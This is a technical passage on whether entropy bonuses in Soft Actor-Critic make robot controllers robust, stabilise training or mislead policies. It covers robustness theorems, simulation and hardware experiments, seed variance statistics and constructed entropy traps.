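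3. Replace the limit on the adversary by a penalty, as in Theorem 4.1. The adversary's best choice now produces the joint entropy of the action and the next state. This splits into the policy's entropy, which is the usual bonus, and the next state's entropy, which is the second term of $\bar r$.

The third step again omits ε, and the omission matters more here. In a task with one step, one state, two actions, and a reward of 1 for either action, the maximum-entropy policy chooses each action half the time. Its entropy is 0.693 and the pessimistic reward is log 1, or 0, so the bound guarantees a reward of exp(0.693), or 2. The policy can earn only 1, or 1.693 with its entropy included. Restoring the constant multiplies the bound by $e^{-\epsilon}$. In this task, ε must be at least 0.693 for the set to contain any dynamics, which lowers the bound to 1 or less.

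For a given ε, the correction doesn't affect which policy maximises the bound, so the main qualitative claim still holds that maximum-entropy training on the pessimistic reward maximises a lower bound on worst-case performance. But the bound can be extremely low in long episodes. With $n$ actions, the set is empty unless ε is at least $T\log n$, and the policy's entropy offsets at most that amount. If the entropy is 0.582 per step, as in the two-action example, and the dynamics are deterministic, the shortfall over 500 steps multiplies the guaranteed return by about $e^{-55}$, even if the dynamics haven't changed.

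Few engineers train on a pessimistic reward, but Eysenbach and Levine suggest that ordinary maximum-entropy training still implicitly solves a robust problem. The reward $r$ in that problem is the one whose pessimistic version is the training reward $\bar r$, so inverting the definition gives $r=\exp(T(\bar r-\mathcal{H}))$. If two actions differ by 0.01 in training reward and an episode has 500 steps, their values of $r$ differ by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. This distortion makes it hard to relate a guarantee about $r$ to whether a robot falls.

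Eysenbach and Levine describe several of these limits. The next state's entropy is hard to compute without a good model of the dynamics, except when the noise is the same everywhere, which makes the entropy constant. Their robust set also differs from those engineers normally use, such as the sets in H-infinity control, which bounds how strongly a system can amplify a disturbance. They say maximum-entropy training may not be robust over the standard sets.

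The set is unusual, as the worked example shows. In a system with Gaussian noise, the adversary may shift the next state by an amount that grows with the square root of ε, but only if it also increases the noise, because the penalty is infinite if the noise stays the same. The set in this example therefore excludes a constant sideways force with no extra randomness, which is an obvious disturbance to test on a robot. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy. A simulator with continuous states and noise-free physics violates this assumption, because its next state is a single point, which has an entropy of minus infinity on a continuous scale.

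### The size of the robust set

Theorem 4.2 states that a suitable ε exists but does not give its size. Lemma 4.3 adds that, for a policy trained on the maximum-entropy objective,

$$\epsilon = T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{H}_{\tilde p}[s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t]+\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t|s_t]\right]\ \ge\ T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t|s_t]\right].$$

The adversary's objective is linear, so its best choice uses the whole budget and the constraint holds with equality. Substituting the adversary's optimal dynamics into the constraint gives ε. Dropping the entropy of the next state gives the inequality. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a larger temperature enlarges the robust set, and that SAC's target entropy sets a lower limit on the set's size.

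The lemma assumes discrete actions, for which entropy is never negative. The proof also needs the next state's entropy to be non-negative, which is always true for discrete states. But SAC was designed for continuous actions, and its default target entropy is −1 per action dimension. For the Minitaur, with eight action dimensions and episodes of 500 steps, the lower limit on ε would be −4,000, which gives no information about the set because ε must be positive anyway.

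The entropy of a continuous action depends on its units, so a negative target does not mean that the robust set is empty. If the software measured a leg's swing in degrees from −30 to 30 instead of on a scale from −1 to 1, the entropy would rise by log 30, or 3.4, and the target would become positive without any change in the robot's behaviour. The KL divergence from a uniform policy avoids this problem because both distributions change scale together. On the scale from −1 to 1, a policy with an entropy of −1 per dimension has a divergence of 1.69 per dimension, or 13.5 in total for the Minitaur. If the reward guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues carries over to continuous actions, it amounts to the return minus 13.5α for every step.

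### Regularisation and robustness as one problem

Entropy bonuses are a form of *regularisation*, which adds a term to an objective to discourage extreme solutions. In a line of work that began separately from Eysenbach and Levine's, researchers study which regulariser corresponds to which robust set. Their practical motive is speed, because algorithms for robust control usually solve a worst-case problem inside every Bellman backup, which becomes slow on large tasks. A regulariser adds little computation.

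Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that a Markov decision process with a regularised policy is a special case of a robust one with an uncertain reward. Policy iteration for uncertain rewards can therefore run as fast as it does for ordinary regularised problems. Uncertain dynamics require another regularisation term, which depends on the value function as well as the policy. Derman and colleagues call a problem with both terms "twice regularised" and develop versions of policy iteration for it, with guarantees of convergence and robustness.

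An example shows why the value function is needed. Suppose a robot may slip on its next step, and the true probability of slipping could be 0.05 higher than in training. If standing has a value of 10 and having slipped has a value of 0, the error can lower the expected return by 0.99 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.5, where 0.99 is the discount factor. If having slipped has a value of 9.9, the reduction is only about 0.005. The policy may have the same entropy in both cases, so an entropy bonus can't distinguish them.

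*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that each policy's worst-case value over an uncertainty set equals its ordinary value minus a regulariser built from that set. An engineer can therefore start with the disturbances of concern and derive the regulariser. Brekelmans and colleagues instead start with a regulariser and derive the disturbances it covers. For KL divergence, the robust set Brekelmans and colleagues derive is larger than that of Derman and colleagues and has a different shape, but both sets lead to the same worst-case objective.

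These results strengthen the case that entropy protects against errors in the reward, within a set that can be specified explicitly. They are also consistent with Theorem 4.2, in that adding an entropy bonus to an unmodified reward is not enough to guarantee robustness to altered dynamics. Derman and colleagues add a term for the value function, and Eysenbach and Levine change the reward, but standard SAC does neither.

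Eysenbach and Levine give a method for choosing a training reward from a list of possible rewards the policy may face. It searches for the reward with the highest maximum-entropy objective among those whose robust sets contain the whole list. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards, the resulting policies averaged 91 per cent of the best achievable worst-case reward. Training on the lowest of the five rewards for each action reached 56 per cent, and choosing at random reached 60 per cent. The method is an approximation, and Eysenbach and Levine tested it only on single decisions.

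### Experiments with altered simulations

Theory thus gives limited reason to expect SAC to withstand changes in a robot's physics. Eysenbach and Levine also tested the idea in simulation, but they mostly used plain rewards, so most of their tests fell outside the strict conditions of Theorem 4.2.

In one experiment, policies were trained to control simulated walking and running robots, then tested after the robots' masses were changed. The comparison included PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods designed for robustness that train a policy against an opponent that interferes with it. Each method was trained with five seeds, and the final policy's return was averaged over 30 episodes. With a large temperature, SAC was at least competitive with PR-MDP and NR-MDP.

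The two rival methods build on DDPG, which is older than SAC, and this alone could explain the result. Eysenbach and Levine therefore gave the rival methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much, except that larger networks made PR-MDP the best method on the one-legged Hopper at high masses. They also ran SAC with a small temperature, which is a better test of entropy because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. They conclude from their analysis and experiments that robustness appears only at relatively large temperatures.

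In another task, a robot arm learns to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. For the test, Eysenbach and Levine placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway along the route and ran 100 episodes per method. The policy trained with entropy had learned many routes and often got round the blocks, while the standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit them. The standard method was TD3 according to the main text, but according to the appendix it was the same SAC code with the temperature cut from 0.01 to 0.00001. If the appendix is right, this comparison isolates the effect of the entropy term well.

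The test also shows why the two reasons for expecting robustness need separate evidence. Getting round the blocks on some attempts depends on sampling actions at random during the test, so a controller that takes the mean action might lose this advantage. The ability to recover from a deviation does not obviously depend on random sampling.

In the same task, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode and measured the return over 100 rollouts for each size of displacement. Policies trained at every temperature did well when the puck was left alone, but only the policy trained at the highest temperature still did well under the larger displacements. This result is better evidence for recovery than the obstacle test, because the puck can end up anywhere around its old position and a fixed alternative route is of little use.

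The last dynamics test used a robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole. For each policy, Eysenbach and Levine used an evolutionary search to find the direction in which moving the hole hurt performance most. Both the standard and the maximum-entropy policy succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and both failed at larger shifts. This test comes closest to the worst-case definition of robustness because the search looked for each policy's weak points.

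In a two-dimensional navigation task with penalized regions near the start, adding noise to a trained standard policy did not give the same result as maximum-entropy training. The maximum-entropy policy acted precisely while passing those regions, varied its actions more afterwards, and often found a way round a new L-shaped obstacle. A standard policy with constant Gaussian noise could also get past the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalized regions. The maximum-entropy policy's precision near those regions fits the earlier calculation, in which SAC's standard deviation shrinks where the critic's peak is sharp.

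Eysenbach and Levine tested altered rewards on four standard control tasks, with five seeds. Both SAC and SVG-0, a similar method without an entropy bonus, achieved high return, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi$. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the average of that reward is return plus entropy, which only SAC is trained to maximise. The test therefore mainly confirms that SAC optimises its own objective.

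These results are hard to apply to SAC as engineers commonly run it, because Eysenbach and Levine fixed the temperature α by hand. They set it to 0.01 for the pushing task with the obstacle and to 10 for a task in which the arm presses a button. The effect of α depends on the scale of the reward, so neither value is large or small in general. The experiments do not show whether automatic tuning to the default target entropy leaves enough randomness for the benefit to appear. Eysenbach and Levine present maximum-entropy training as a simple robust method and do not claim that it is the best available.

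### The Minitaur outside its training conditions

The best-known physical evidence comes from the Minitaur robot, which trained only on a flat floor. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then tested it on unfamiliar terrain. It walked up and down a slope, pushed through a barrier of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs, succeeding in all ten repetitions of the tests. It also recovered in all ten tests in which someone pushed it backwards for about a second or sideways for about half a second.

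These results show that a policy trained with SAC can work on real hardware outside its training conditions. But ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The results also don't show that entropy was responsible. The researchers say the policy generalises because SAC maximises entropy, but they did not train a second robot policy without the entropy term.

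Other features of the set-up could have helped. For safety, the researchers chose weak settings for the lower-level motor controller, which made the legs yield under load. Legs that yield can absorb bumps and pushes whatever the policy does. The learned gait also had a much wider stance and a lower standing height than the manufacturer's. Training with noisy actions might have produced the wide stance, but so might the reward's penalty for rolling to the side. The paper compares the speed and shape of the two gaits but reports no terrain tests of the manufacturer's gait.

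In simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues did compare SAC with another learning algorithm, PPO. Their SAC policy withstood half-second sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, although it had never been pushed during training. The best policy from 1,000 PPO training runs withstood at most 130 newtons. They are more cautious here and write only that they "suspect" entropy maximisation is the cause. PPO also differs from SAC in many other ways, including how it estimates values and whether it reuses old data, so this comparison can't show that entropy alone caused the 90-newton gap. A cleaner test would be to train the same simulated robot with the same SAC code at a temperature close to zero and then apply the same pushes.

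## The view that entropy mainly stabilises training

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with and without its entropy terms, but they measured how training went, not how the controller responded to a push. With the entropy terms, runs from different seeds gave much more similar results. Some researchers think this is the main effect of entropy. On this view, entropy helps the optimiser by keeping the policy from settling too early and by smoothing the objective, so more training runs succeed. This does not imply anything about whether the finished controller can carry a heavier load.

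### Settling too early

The best standard deviation σ without an entropy term was zero in the earlier calculation for a critic with a parabola-shaped peak. Every update therefore reduces σ, whether the mean sits on the best peak or a minor one. Once σ is tiny, the robot tries almost the same action each time it reaches a given state. The replay buffer fills with these actions, and the critic gets no new data on the alternatives.

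The entropy term pushes the policy to widen with strength $\alpha/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. At a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a curvature of 20, once $\sigma$ has shrunk to 0.01, this push is 20, while the opposing push to narrow is only 0.2.

Randomness also changes the surface that the optimiser climbs. Suppose the return $f(a)$ depends on a single action. A deterministic policy that chooses μ earns $f(\mu)$, while a Gaussian policy centred on μ earns an average over the neighbourhood,

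$$J_\sigma(\mu)=\int f(a)\,\mathcal N(a;\mu,\sigma^2)\,da.$$

Averaging flattens narrow features more than wide ones. If $f$ contains a regular ripple of wavelength λ, the average multiplies the ripple's height by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. At the standard deviation of 0.089 that corresponds to SAC's default target entropy, a ripple with a wavelength of 0.2 keeps 2 per cent of its height and one with a wavelength of 2 keeps 96 per cent. SAC's actor follows the slope of the critic averaged over sampled actions, so the same averaging smooths out narrow errors in the critic, such as small false peaks.

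### Probing the objective

A neural network has far too many weights for anyone to plot the objective as a surface. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, measured its shape with random probes instead. Starting from a policy with weights θ, they pick a random direction $d$ of length 1, take a step of size $h$ along it, and take an equal step the other way. The resulting changes in the objective $O$ are $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$. If the surface is close to quadratic near θ, then

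$$\Delta^+-\Delta^-=2h\,\nabla O\cdot d,\qquad \Delta^++\Delta^-=h^2\,d^{\mathsf T}Hd,$$

where $\nabla O$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The difference between the two changes gives the slope in that direction, and their sum gives the curvature. If the objective rises by 1 on one side and falls by 1 on the other, the policy is on an even slope. If it falls by 1 on both sides, the policy is at the top of something, at least in that direction. The researchers repeat this for many directions. They also evaluate the objective along the straight line between two trained policies, to see whether a valley separates them.

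Ahmed and colleagues began with a five-by-five grid that had a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not explain failures. About a quarter of the random starting points still led to the policy that collects the poorer reward. Around that policy, the objective was almost flat, curving slightly downward in every direction probed, and a sharp valley lay between the two policies. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training, no run ended at the poorer reward. With the bonus, the objective rose in many directions from the poorer policy, and a path without the valley connected that policy to the better one.

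For more realistic tasks, they trained simulated robots with Gaussian policies and set the standard deviation by hand, which fixes the entropy. On the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, policies with a standard deviation above 0.1 learned faster than those at 0.1 and reached final returns two to eight times as high, measured with the noise switched off. The best learning rate was ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1. The probes suggest that this is because the curvature swung widely during training at low entropy, and less so at high entropy. With wide swings, a step size that was safe at one moment was too large at the next.

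One poor Hopper policy shows the effect on the final result. With the noise off, the surface curved detectably downwards in about 85 per cent of the directions, which suggests a local peak. With the noise at a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of that curvature was too small to distinguish from sampling error, and the objective rose steadily along the line to a much better policy. Some, but not all, of the other pairs of policies on Hopper and Walker had similar paths between them.

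More entropy did not have a smoothing effect on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner. It barely changed the swings in curvature, policies at every noise level reached similar final returns, and the researchers found no pair of policies that extra noise connected. They point out that HalfCheetah's mechanics are very similar to those of Hopper and Walker, and that testing only those two would have led them to a different conclusion. Their paper does not explain why only some tasks respond.

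It is uncertain how far this applies to SAC. Ahmed and colleagues used a plain policy-gradient method without a learned critic, policies with hundreds of weights, and five seeds per setting, and they acknowledge that the statistical power is limited. SAC's default entropy target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, close to the value of 0.1 at which the Hopper experiments went badly. However, SAC usually starts out far more random than its target, so any smoothing of this kind probably has most of its effect early in training. That would resemble the grid experiment, in which the entropy bonus also shrank during training.

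### Taking the entropy out of SAC

The most direct evidence that entropy stabilises SAC's training comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. Haarnoja and colleagues ran it on the harder of their two simulated humanoids, which has 21 action dimensions. They trained SAC with five seeds and a deterministic variant with another five, and plotted each run separately. SAC's runs stayed close together, while the deterministic runs varied widely. They concluded that learning a random policy with entropy maximisation can "drastically stabilize training".

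The deterministic variant also differed from SAC in ways other than the missing entropy bonus:

- It explored with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, whereas SAC learns how much noise to use in each state.
- Its critics' targets used the policy's single chosen action in the next state, so they lacked the averaging over nearby actions that sampling provides.
- It had no separate network for the state value, the component that the second SAC paper later dropped.

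Both variants updated their target networks by copying the current weights across at intervals, instead of using SAC's usual slow average. The update rule therefore cannot explain the gap, but this also made the SAC in this comparison slightly non-standard.

The experiment therefore shows that the combination of random policy, learned noise, entropy bonus and value network gave more consistent runs than a deterministic alternative, but not how much each part contributed. A variant with random actions of fixed width and no entropy bonus would have helped to separate the effect of the noise from that of the bonus. The gap also appeared on only one task. Haarnoja and colleagues report in an appendix that the deterministic variant performed comparably to SAC on the other five, so the benefit may be confined to tasks that are hard to learn.

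In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) kept the entropy term in the actor's update but removed it from the critic's target, where it acts as an extra reward for reaching states in which the policy will be random. They compared this variant, SACLite, with SAC on 26 simulated tasks, with nine seeds in their training plots.

SAC and SACLite performed almost identically on four standard walking and running tasks. SACLite did better on several others, and much better on two in which a robot arm moves a box. Yu and colleagues offer an explanation that counts against the view that entropy stabilises training. The temperature starts high and falls during training, so the entropy part of the critic's target keeps shifting even when the task reward doesn't change. Subtracting the running average of the entropy reward closed most of the gap in the box-pushing task,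 which supports this explanation. It helped only partly in the pick-and-place task, so the entropy reward must have done some other harm there.

If entropy helps mostly through the actor's update, it looks like a training aid, and the theorems about the full maximum-entropy objective explain less of its benefit. Yu and colleagues also put a new L-shaped obstacle in the way of both trained policies, much as Eysenbach and Levine had done. Averaged over 500 episodes, SAC scored 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. Removing the entropy reward therefore didn't hurt in that test, although a single navigation task is weak evidence about robustness in general. None of their variants removed entropy from the actor, so they didn't measure how much the remaining term contributes, and its contribution has to be inferred.

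### What five seeds can show

The first SAC paper's claim of "very similar performance across different random seeds" rests on five runs per task, which was normal practice. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that every deep reinforcement learning paper in one well-known review had used five seeds or fewer, as had the review itself.

That review, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. It then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can arise but not how often. But a researcher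 who had labelled one group "baseline" and the other "new method" would have had a publishable result. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, found the same problem with DDPG, the deterministic algorithm that SAC's ablation imitates. They also mention that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

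Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed better statistics for small numbers of runs. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, draws at random from each task's runs, with replacement, to build a new set of the original size. It calculates the new set's overall score, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores. They recommend using this with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. In their tests, the intervals were too narrow with three runs, and they are less useful for a single task with few runs.

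These tools compare how algorithms score on average, but they are poorly suited to questions about bad runs. The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the results, and a bootstrap only resamples the observed runs, so it can't produce a run worse than the worst of them.

Reporting only five runs can hide failures. Suppose someone trains 100 controllers. Ninety-nine earn returns between 5,000 and 6,000, and one falls over at once and earns 200. If a paper reports five of the 100, chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that it leaves out the failure. The paper will then show a narrow band, less than 1,000 wide, and its readers will conclude that the algorithm is stable. Reporting the mean of all 100 would hardly help, since the failure lowers it by only about 1 per cent. Even if 20 of the 100 controllers had failed, five random picks would miss all of them about one time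 in three.

The same holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The next run has a one-in-six chance of being worse than all five before it, because each of the six is equally likely to be the worst. On average, the range of five runs covers only two thirds of the results the algorithm would produce.

### What a hundred seeds show

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran SAC and PPO 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On 48 of these they also ran TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the robot and plan with it. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, divided by the range of possible returns. Unlike a confidence interval on the mean, this gap does not shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows. They took 5 per cent as a reasonable value because it was the largest spread in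 their experiments with supervised learning, such as image classification.

The spreads below are averages over the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms made some progress. The last column counts the tasks, out of 48, on which even the 95th percentile run had a return below 200 out of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Spread over the whole of training | Spread over the last 100,000 steps | Tasks with little or no learning |
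|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 19 |

SAC is thus more consistent than PPO, but its returns still vary widely between runs. Towards the end of training, a good run and a bad run differed by about 250 points out of 1,000 on average. The spread was larger at the end than over training as a whole, so the runs had not converged on similar returns when training stopped.

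The least variable algorithm was TD-MPC, and the settings that Tanaka and Mahmood list for it contain no entropy weight. TD-MPC2 has a small entropy weight and varied more, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell whether entropy made TD-MPC2 more variable. TD-MPC's result does show that an algorithm can train more consistently than SAC without an entropy bonus.

Common ways of summarising runs would have hidden part of this. Only about a third of the PPO and SAC results were compatible with a bell-shaped distribution, and some had two separate clusters. When PPO learned to swing up a pendulum, 30 per cent of its runs failed, but the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not extend low enough to include them. Tanaka and Mahmood's own measure also leaves out the five worst runs of every hundred. They chose it partly so that no single run could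 distort the figure, and they plot every run alongside it.

Their returns were measured during training, while the policy was still changing and exploring. A finished controller with exploration switched off might vary either less or more between seeds. They also did not include TD3, the deterministic algorithm closest to SAC.

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) partly fills that gap. It compares a new method with SAC and TD3 on 12 tasks, with ten seeds for each, and reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals. SAC performed better overall than the other two. This is good evidence about typical performance, but it doesn't settle whether SAC's results vary less between seeds than TD3's. The two algorithms also differ in ways other than their use of entropy.

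Applied work still often relies on five seeds. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a study of two-armed space robots, trains each algorithm five times for four million steps. It rightly cautions that five runs give low statistical power, and describes differences only as distinguishable or indistinguishable at that sample size. But rare training outcomes, which five runs may not show, matter especially to the operator of a robot in orbit.

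### From training runs to a single controller

If entropy does make training more consistent, the practical value depends on how controllers are tested and used. If engineers train ten controllers in simulation, test each one and keep the best, a bad seed wastes little more than computing time. But if a robot learns while it works, or a company retrains its controller every month and installs it without full testing, a bad seed leaves a machine running on a bad controller. Tanaka and Mahmood are thinking of robots that learn while they work when they call variation between runs a safety concern.

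Failed runs often have similar returns across seeds, which makes an algorithm look consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore left 27 tasks out of their comparison of spreads. On half of the 48 tasks, at least 95 of SAC's 100 runs stayed below 200 points. Reporting only the variation between seeds could have made some of those tasks look like successes.

Consistently high returns across seeds show that the training procedure is reliable, but they do not show that any of the resulting controllers is safe, because every seed uses the same reward and simulator. If the reward does not penalise hitting a person, or the simulated floor is never wet, a perfectly consistent algorithm will produce the same fault in every controller.

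## The view that entropy can lead a controller to fail

The entropy bonus can cause a fault that every training run shares. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) consider tasks with critical states, where only a narrow range of actions works. A policy that stays within that range has low entropy and earns little bonus. But once a robot is beyond recovery, all actions are about equally bad, so the policy can act at random and receive the full bonus. If the bonus outweighs the difference in reward, the maximum-entropy objective assigns a higher value to the unrecoverable state than to the critical one. Longer training doesn't help, because the policy is already optimal for that objective.

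### A problem with two decisions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. From the starting state, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and any other action ends it with a reward of −20. In the bad state, every action ends the episode with a reward of −1. The best plan is to choose a negative action first and then an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

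The soft value of a state under the best maximum-entropy policy is $\alpha\log Z$, by the identity used earlier for a single decision. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, and with the final reward discounted once because it arrives a step after the action, the two values are

$$V(\text{good})=\log\left(0.2\,e^{0.99}+1.8\,e^{-19.8}\right)\approx-0.62,\qquad V(\text{bad})=\log\left(2\,e^{-0.99}\right)\approx-0.30.$$

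The bad state scores higher under the maximum-entropy objective. Its actions can vary freely over a range of width 2, while the good state's useful actions span a width of 0.2. This tenfold difference gives the bad state an entropy advantage of log 10, or 2.30, which exceeds the good state's advantage of 1.98 in discounted reward.

Appendix A.1 of the paper gives soft Q-values of −0.603 and −0.304 at the starting state. The calculation leaves the final reward undiscounted, so the soft values are −0.609 and −0.307, and multiplying them by 0.99 gives the published figures. The arithmetic is correct under that convention, and the order of the two states is the same.

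At other temperatures, the chance of the −20 outcome is negligible near the point where the order changes. The good state is then worth $0.99+\alpha\log 0.2$ and the bad one $-0.99+\alpha\log 2$. They are equal at

$$\alpha=\frac{1.98}{\log 10}\approx 0.86,$$

or 0.87 if the final reward is undiscounted. Below this critical temperature the good state has the higher soft value, and above it the bad state does. The exact maximum-entropy policy changes gradually around this point:

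| Temperature α | Soft value of the good state | Soft value of the bad state | Rollouts that reach the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.23 | 0.40 | 21% |
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.30 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.64 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 99.9% |

At α = 1, the exact policy therefore enters the bad state in 58 per cent of rollouts. According to Zhang and colleagues, almost all rollouts of SAC itself end there. SAC's Gaussian policy explains part of the difference. A Gaussian cannot spread evenly across the good state's band, because its tails would reach the actions with a penalty of 20. The learned policy had a standard deviation of only 0.027 in the good state, which lowers its entropy and further reduces that state's soft value. For the best possible Gaussian, the critical temperature falls to about 0.73.

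The appendix gives soft Q-values for the learned Gaussians of −1.696 on the good side and −0.485 on the bad side. A direct calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives about −1.20 and −0.31. Both pairs favour the bad side more strongly than the exact calculation does, but a policy that followed either pair exactly would go to the bad side in only 71 to 77 per cent of rollouts. SAC's mean action, however, settled near the middle of the right half of the range, whereas PPO learned to go left. A controller that always took SAC's mean action would enter the bad state every time.

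### How much return the bonus can outweigh

The example generalises to a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has $d$ action dimensions, and in each of them only a fraction $f$ of the range works. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over this band has an entropy $d\log(1/f)$ below the maximum. The best maximum-entropy policy can therefore give up at most

$$\alpha\, d\,\log(1/f)$$

of reward per step. If it gave up more, the policy that stays in the band would score higher on the same objective.

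For a four-rotor aircraft that must keep each rotor within a tenth of its range, the limit at α = 0.2 is 1.84 units of reward per step, or a discounted total of 184 at γ = 0.99 if the situation lasts indefinitely. A robot on its back can collect the entropy bonus at every step by flailing for the rest of the episode, unless the simulator ends the episode when the robot falls.

This limit applies to the exact optimum of the objective. A neural network trained by SAC may do worse for other reasons, such as errors in the critic.

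### Adding a trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues then show how to build such a trap into any problem with continuous actions. They call the construction an *entropy bifurcation extension*. It changes what happens after a chosen state $s$:

1. For every state $s'$ that can follow $s$, add an intermediate state. Actions in $s$ that used to lead to $s'$ now lead to this intermediate state.
2. Divide the actions available in the intermediate state into two sets, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Actions in $A_1$ lead on to $s'$, and actions in $A_2$ lead to a new terminal state, from which there is no return.
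3. Choose the sizes of the two sets and the reward at the new terminal state.

Write $Q_1$ for the value of going on to $s'$ and $Q_2$ for the value of the dead end. The soft value of the intermediate state is

$$V=\alpha\log\left(|A_1|\,e^{Q_1/\alpha}+|A_2|\,e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right),$$

where $|A_1|$ and $|A_2|$ are the widths of the two sets. A narrow $A_1$ lowers this value and a wide $A_2$ raises it, so a designer can set it to any number. In state $s$, the maximum-entropy policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of these values. By working backwards from a desired policy $\pi$, with $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)$, the designer can produce almost any behaviour in $s$. The soft value of $s$ itself stays the same, so the policy in earlier states doesn't change.

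The width of a set does not affect the ordinary return. A policy that maximises return picks an action in $A_1$ as long as the dead end is worth less than going on. The designer can ensure this by making $A_2$ wide instead of giving it a high reward. The detour adds one step of discounting, but a reward of $(1-\gamma)V(s')$ for actions in $A_1$ offsets this, since $(1-\gamma)V(s')+\gamma V(s')=V(s')$. The true optimum is therefore unchanged.

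Theorem 5.5 states that the extension can give the maximum-entropy policy any distribution over actions in $s$ without changing the rest of the original problem. A corollary applies the extension to every state at once. The maximum-entropy policy can then be as bad as the worst policy for the original problem, even though the best achievable return does not change. The proof doesn't involve neural networks or sampling, so better networks or more data would not prevent this failure.

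The theorem's claim about "any distribution" holds in full only where each action leads to a different state, because the proof gives each action its own value by adjusting the state that follows it. If several actions lead to the same next state, as all negative actions do in the two-decision problem, they share one value and the policy must make them equally likely. The construction can then shift probability only between groups of actions, which may still be enough to do great harm.

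The widths required are also extreme when the next states differ greatly in value. Suppose one next state is worth 10 and another 0. To make them equally attractive at α = 1, the free range in front of the worthless state must be about 22,000 times as wide as the band in front of the valuable one. At α = 0.2, the ratio is about $5\times10^{21}$. The outcome can be "arbitrarily bad" because the designer may choose any widths, whereas a robot's motors have fixed ranges.

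The theorem proves that for every temperature there is a problem that misleads the policy, but a given problem need not mislead it at every temperature. In the two-decision problem, any α below 0.86 restores the right order. Experiments are needed to determine how often ordinary tasks combine a narrow band of useful actions with a hopeless state that leaves the policy free to act at random.

### Six control tasks

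Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO in simulation, with five seeds per algorithm and a fixed α of 0.2 for SAC. PPO had no entropy bonus. SAC did worse on three tasks that demand precise control:

- **Vehicle.** A car follows a quarter-circle track at high speed, with tyres that can slip. Each rollout starts in a position where the car must steer promptly to get onto the track.
- **Quadrotor.** A drone with four independently controlled rotors follows a straight path after a small disturbance.
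- **Opencat.** A small four-legged robot, modelled on a commercial kit, walks by moving eight joints.

It did better than PPO on the other three:

- **Acrobot.** A two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow swings upright and balances.
- **Obstacle2D.** A point must reach a goal behind a wall, with a reward of 500 for arriving and a penalty of 200 for hitting the wall.
- **Hopper.** The one-legged robot hops forward.

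SAC quickly learns to fly in a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where it controls only the total thrust and the pitch. With control of all four rotors, SAC fails every time, while PPO succeeds. The full version has twice as many action dimensions and is less stable. Both differences should strengthen an entropy trap, but they also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to entropy.

On the tasks where SAC did better, PPO had the opposite problem and narrowed its range of actions too early. In Obstacle2D, moving straight towards the goal earns reward until a wall blocks the way. PPO's policy settled in front of it, and the policy's standard deviation shrank until it no longer tried actions that led around the wall. SAC kept trying a wider range of actions and found a way past. On Acrobot, PPO also narrowed too early, and the arm swung up but repeatedly fell again.

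### Soft and plain Q-values in critical states

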